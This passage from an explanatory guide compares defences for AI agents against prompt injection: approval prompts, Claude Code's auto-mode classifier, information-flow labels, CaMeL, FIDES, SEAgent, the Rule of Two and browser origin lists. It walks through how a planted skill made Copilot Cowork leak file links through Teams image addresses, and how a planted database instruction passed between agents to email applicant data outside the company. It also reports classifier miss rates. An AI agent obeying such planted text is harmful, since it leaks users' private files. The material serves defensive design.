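Suppose the assistant asks the employee, "Post reply to ticket 4512?" She can't tell from this question that the reply quotes the discount policy. To catch the leak, she needs to see the full reply, who will be able to read it, and which documents the assistant opened before writing it. It would also help to know whether she can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing this in the prompt.

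Many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code that script contains. In 80, the agent had automatic approval, which some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

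A prompt about one action can also hide the combined effect of several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. For ticket 4512, the screen could show that the assistant has just opened a staff-only file and is about to write to an outsider.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

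Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. It does not say how many users or prompts the figure covers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

Users can approve nearly every prompt and still be reviewing carefully, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The share of dangerous commands that users catch is a better measure of how carefully they review.

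Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own software. But neither point easily explains why testers did worse as a session went on.

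*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among people who review code written by agents. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's reviews. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, so the rise doesn't prove that reviewers missed more faults.

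People seem to pay more attention when deciding on a whole task than on a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The support team might therefore do better to review the morning's draft replies in one list, before the assistant posts any of them, than to answer 40 separate prompts.

### The exemption in Copilot Cowork

Another way to reduce prompts is to exempt actions that look harmless. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, works with a user's mail, files and Teams messages. Microsoft says the agent asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, that the prompt includes a preview for certain actions, such as email, and that users can choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation.

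PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an exception for messages addressed to the user, which Cowork sent without asking. Users could not change this. The exemption seems reasonable because no outsider receives the message.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user uploads a skill, a file of reusable instructions, in which five of the 81 lines are planted. When the user asks for a recap of the week's work, Cowork follows the planted lines and obtains links that let anyone download the user's files without signing in. Cowork puts the links into image addresses in a Teams message and sends it to the user. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images from the attacker's server, which receives the links.

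The attack needed permission to read files and to send a message to one fixed, trusted person. It worked in all five trials. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, leaked more documents than the default setting because it searched more thoroughly for recent work.

There were only five trials, and the user had to install the attacker's skill. Still, the exemption was flawed because it depended on who would receive the message, not on what Teams would do when displaying it. An approval prompt might not have helped much either, since the user would have seen a recap addressed to herself. Blocking outside images in messages the agent writes would prevent this form of the attack. PromptArmor suggests that administrators block file downloads, but this also stops employees from printing files or opening them in desktop applications.

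### Software as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that reviews proposed actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Some routine actions, such as reading files, skip this check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Text planted in tool results therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and neither can a misled agent's explanations of its actions.

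In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. In the later study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

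Anthropic also reports that none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the average success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09% without it. Apollo Research designed a different set of attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it.

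In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An administrator who expects a person to review every write should therefore check which mode employees use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

Attackers can also adapt to a classifier. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When attackers could revise their attempts, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study predates auto mode, but it is a good reason to include at least some conditions that don't depend on a model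 recognising an attack.

### Two classical rules for moving data

In the 1970s, computer scientists developed rules that decide whether a program may write data based on where the data came from and where it is going. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects secrets by preventing a program that has read secret data from writing to a less protected place. Kenneth Biba's model protects trusted records from corruption by not letting data from untrusted sources alter them.

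To apply both rules to an agent, give each item it reads a secrecy level s and a trust level t. After the agent has read n items, its session has

secrecy = max(s₁, …, sₙ) and trust = min(t₁, …, tₙ).

It may write to a place d only if

secrecy ≤ s(d) and trust ≥ t(d).

The first condition comes from Bell and LaPadula and the second from Biba. (Biba's strictest version would forbid a trusted program to read untrusted data at all. This version lets the agent read a ticket but lowers the session's trust level.)

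For the support assistant, secrecy is 0 for information customers may see and 1 for information only staff may see. Trust is 0 for text from outsiders and 1 for records that staff rely on.

| Step | Session's secrecy | Session's trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stranger's ticket | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| Open the discount policy | 1 | 0 | Allowed |
| Reply on the ticket (s = 0, t = 0) | 1 | 0 | Blocked, because staff-only data could reach an outsider |
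| Edit the refund policy (s = 1, t = 1) | 1 | 0 | Blocked, because an outsider's text could change a trusted record |
| Save a note in a staff folder for unchecked claims (s = 1, t = 0) | 1 | 0 | Allowed |

The rules stop the leak no matter how the stranger words the ticket. They would also limit the damage from the false refund rule in Friday's summary if the email kept its trust level of 0. A later session that read the false rule could repeat it to a customer but couldn't use it to edit the refund policy.

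Two levels aren't enough to enforce a rule that one customer may not see another's invoices. That rule requires a list of permitted readers for each item. The first condition then becomes the one for shared channels, which is that everyone who can see the post must also be allowed to read the document.

The rules also block a lot of legitimate work. Once the assistant has opened a staff-only file, it can't answer any customer in that session, even with a reply that uses nothing from the file. If issuing a refund requires a trust level of 1, no customer's request can lead to a refund. Someone has to make exceptions by lowering an item's secrecy level or raising its trust level. An employee can do this by answering a prompt, and the question can be specific, such as whether this customer may see a sentence from the refund policy.

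### CaMeL

Tracking each value separately avoids some of these blocks. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, does this by having a model write a program before any ticket can influence it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to answer ticket 4512. A planning model receives her request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a short Python program to fetch the ticket, extract the order number, find the invoices, draft a reply and post it. To get information from the ticket's text, the program calls a second model that has no tools. It stores the result in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives. The software running the program records which sources each value depends on, and checks every tool call against the company's policies before making it.

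The stranger's paragraph reaches only the second model, so it can't add a step that opens the discount policy. But if the program already searches the document store using words from the ticket, the stranger could steer that search to the discount policy. The policy check then has to block the reply because it depends on a file the stranger isn't allowed to read.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems of cooperating agents, using five models and an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The researchers turned off CaMeL's policies on data, so these figures measure only the protection from fixing the program in advance.

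They report that on the original AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than filtering tools or marking outside text, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads are the most likely to suffer. The program can choose among its existing branches, but a ticket can't add a new one. If a customer's problem needs a check that the planning model didn't include, the assistant can't perform it without a new plan.

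### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES tracks labels on content while letting the agent choose its next step as it works. According to Microsoft (2026), every piece of content has a trust label and a confidentiality label, and both follow the content through tool calls. Before a sensitive tool runs, software checks the labels against the company's policy. FIDES can also hide selected information from the planning model, so reading a ticket doesn't have to make everything else in the session untrusted.

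Evoke Security's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* explains that FIDES distinguishes tools with consequential actions from tools that send data out. A tool that sends data out may run only if the recipients are allowed to read that data. For the support assistant, issuing a refund is consequential, and posting a reply sends data out. FIDES would block a reply containing the discount policy if the policy's label did not allow the reply's recipients to read it.

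FIDES's checks stopped every prompt injection in Microsoft's tests. With reasoning models, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner, and 24% more after the researchers adjusted its prompts. Evoke Security concludes that FIDES makes agents both safer and more capable. However, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the FIDES paper, reports a modest loss in capability compared with systems without security guarantees. The 16% and 24% gains are therefore probably over a simpler planner that faced the same checks.

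The paper claims only "explicit secrecy", which covers private data that the agent copies into a call. An outsider can still sometimes learn private information from the fact that a call happened. For example, if the agent sends a standard message only to customers whom staff have flagged for fraud, the message contains no private data, but receiving it reveals the flag.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its software kit for building agents. Microsoft also describes a way for MCP servers to attach labels to their results. Clients that don't support the labels still work, but presumably without the protection. As with `readOnlyHint`, a label is only as reliable as the server that writes it. If a mail server labeled its whole mailbox "trusted", a stranger's email would count as the company's own text.

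### Policies for paths between tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent as a mandatory access control framework, meaning that the agent can't change or ignore the policy. SEAgent labels tools and databases, records how information moves between tools, and compares the path with the policy. Depending on the policy, it blocks the next call, allows it or asks the user.

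One example is a home assistant that reads messages left by guests and can open the front door. The owner could forbid any path from a guest's message to the door. Even a convincing message would not open the door, because the policy applies regardless of what the message says.

None of the attacks in Ji and colleagues' tests succeeded against SEAgent, and it completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from each other, completed up to 34% fewer. But Ji and colleagues measured attacks on one pair of benchmarks and ordinary work on another. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy.

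Labels on tools are easier to maintain than labels on every document, but less precise. If the refund policy and the discount policy come from the same file-reading tool, a rule about that tool can't permit one and forbid the other. The company would have to put them in separate data stores or have an employee decide each time.

### A reader that can't write

The company can also divide the work between two models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In several of its designs, a model without tools reads the untrusted text and returns a result in a restricted form.

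For the support assistant, the reader could fill in three fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Problem | Double charge, late delivery, refund request, other |
| Order number | Eight digits |
| Month | 1 to 12 |

Ordinary software rejects any other value. The writer receives the fields but never the ticket, looks up the order and posts a reply. There are 4 × 10⁸ × 12 possible results, so the stranger can pass at most about 32 bits to the writer. That is roughly four characters of text, too few for an instruction to quote the discount policy.

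The stranger can still enter false values, such as someone else's order number. The writer may then send him that customer's details, so the software must check that the order belongs to the person who opened the ticket.

Restricting the values a field can hold matters more than having named fields. Planted content got into most of Cheng and Tsao's structured summaries, which allowed free text. If the writer needs to pass on free text, it can refer to the text by a variable name without ever reading it, and ordinary software inserts the text at the end.

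This arrangement suits frequent, predictable requests. An unusual request, such as one from a customer who found someone else's passport in their parcel, would fall under "other", and an employee would have to answer it.

A looser design, plan-then-execute, fixes the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send the day's schedule to his boss. The agent commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can still change the body of the email, but not the recipient. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, warn that an attacker could use this to send a phishing message to a company's chief executive. They recommend requiring a person's approval for critical actions.

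### How separate permissions recombine

Dividing permissions among agents doesn't help if the agents can pass everything to each other. Suppose one agent reads contracts and saves summaries in a shared folder, while another reads the folder and emails suppliers. Neither has permission to both read contracts and send email, but together they can email what a contract says to a supplier.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such combinations before an organisation puts its agents to work. Let W(U) be the places where agent U can write and R(V) the places that agent V can read. U may be able to influence V if

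W(U) ∩ R(V) ≠ ∅,

meaning that V can read at least one place where U can write. Parisel also counts any direct channel between two agents as influence in both directions, since the agent that delegates a task reads the result. The method keeps the links whose potential impact exceeds a threshold the organisation sets. It then assesses each agent by its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach through these links.

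This also identifies agents that can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. The method shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Parisel illustrates it with an invented company instead of testing it on working agents. It would flag the reader and writer above even though only three short fields pass between them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a failure of this kind in a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. One agent reads the database, which contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent doesn't follow the instruction, but includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which can send email and Slack messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it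 sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the outside address.

As a remedy, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. In their tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%, but the system completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

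### The Agents Rule of Two

Most companies can't rebuild their agents in these ways, but they can decide which capabilities to combine. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them.

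For an agent that manages email, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, removing access to private data, or restricting what the agent can send. The support assistant has all three properties and must read strangers' tickets, so the company has to restrict its access to private data or its writes.

Willison welcomed the rule because it covers damage as well as the data theft his lethal trifecta describes. He later added a passage to *New prompt injection papers* objecting that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state "safe". An agent without access to private data can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete a public page or post spam. Meta has since relabelled the diagram, and its article describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

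Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs during a session. The agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid this, because their version counts every property the session has had. Their version is easier to enforce but stricter than necessary here. The planted text stays in the agent's context after the switch, but the agent can't send out the files unless it regains a way to communicate.

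The rule's weakest point is its fallback, which lets an agent with all three properties continue under human approval. Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning without reading it.

### Readable and writable websites

An agent that controls a browser can reach every site where the user is signed in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's plan to limit this by giving each task two lists of origins, which are roughly websites. The agent can read pages from sites on the first list, and it can also click and type on sites on the second. If the user asks it to order the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site should be on the first list, the grocery site on the second, and the user's bank on neither.

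In Chrome, a gating function that sees no untrusted web content decides whether a site is relevant to the task before adding it to one of two lists. The browser can then withhold the content of sites that aren't on either list. A separate model, which sees only a description of each proposed action, vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user before making payments or sending messages.

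In December 2025, Google's first version tracked only the writable list, so it did not yet fully distinguish reading from writing. Even the complete design only limits where the agent can act. An attacker who posts a review on the grocery site is planting text on a site where the agent may type. The ticket desk has the same problem, because the assistant must be able to write where the stranger can read.

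### Drafts and fixed recipients

Some services can offer a narrower write in place of a dangerous one. If the assistant can save a draft but not send it, an employee has to open the message and send it herself. She may skim it, as with other forms of approval, but she sees the message as the customer will. The company should check that the draft tool's token doesn't also permit sending, and that opening a draft doesn't load outside images.

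Software can limit who receives a message without human oversight, whatever the model writes. The mail tool could accept only addresses inside the company, and the ticket tool could reply only to the person who opened the ticket. These limits would have stopped the applicant data from going to an outside address, but not the Copilot Cowork leak, because the message went to the right person, or the discount policy leak, because the stranger was supposed to receive a reply.

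### What each method guarantees and prevents

The methods differ most in whether they would stop the stranger from getting the discount policy:

| Method | What it guarantees | Work it prevents or slows | Does it stop the discount policy leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Nothing happens without a person's consent | Anything that runs unattended | Only if the employee notices |
| Approval by a classifier | Nothing, though it blocks many dangerous actions | The few harmless actions it blocks | Perhaps |
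| Labels on data | Data doesn't go where its label forbids | Replies that use staff-only files | Yes, if the labels are right |
| A program fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | Planted text can't add actions | Tasks with steps nobody foresaw | Yes, if a policy also checks the reply's sources |
| Reader and writer with fixed fields | Only permitted values reach the writer | Unusual requests | Yes |
| Agents Rule of Two | No unsupervised session has all three properties | Unattended work that needs all three | Yes, if the company removes private data |
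| Lists of sites | The agent acts only on listed sites | Tasks that need an unexpected site | No |
| Drafts | The agent can't send anything itself | Immediate replies | Only if the employee notices |
| Fixed recipients | Messages go only to permitted people | Contact with anyone new | No |

These guarantees assume that the software enforcing them works and that nobody has left an exemption like the one in Copilot Cowork.

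The company can use different methods for different tickets. If 30 of the morning's 40 tickets fit the three fields, a reader and writer can answer those without supervision. An employee then has ten drafts to check instead of 40, which saves time and makes her more likely to read each one carefully.
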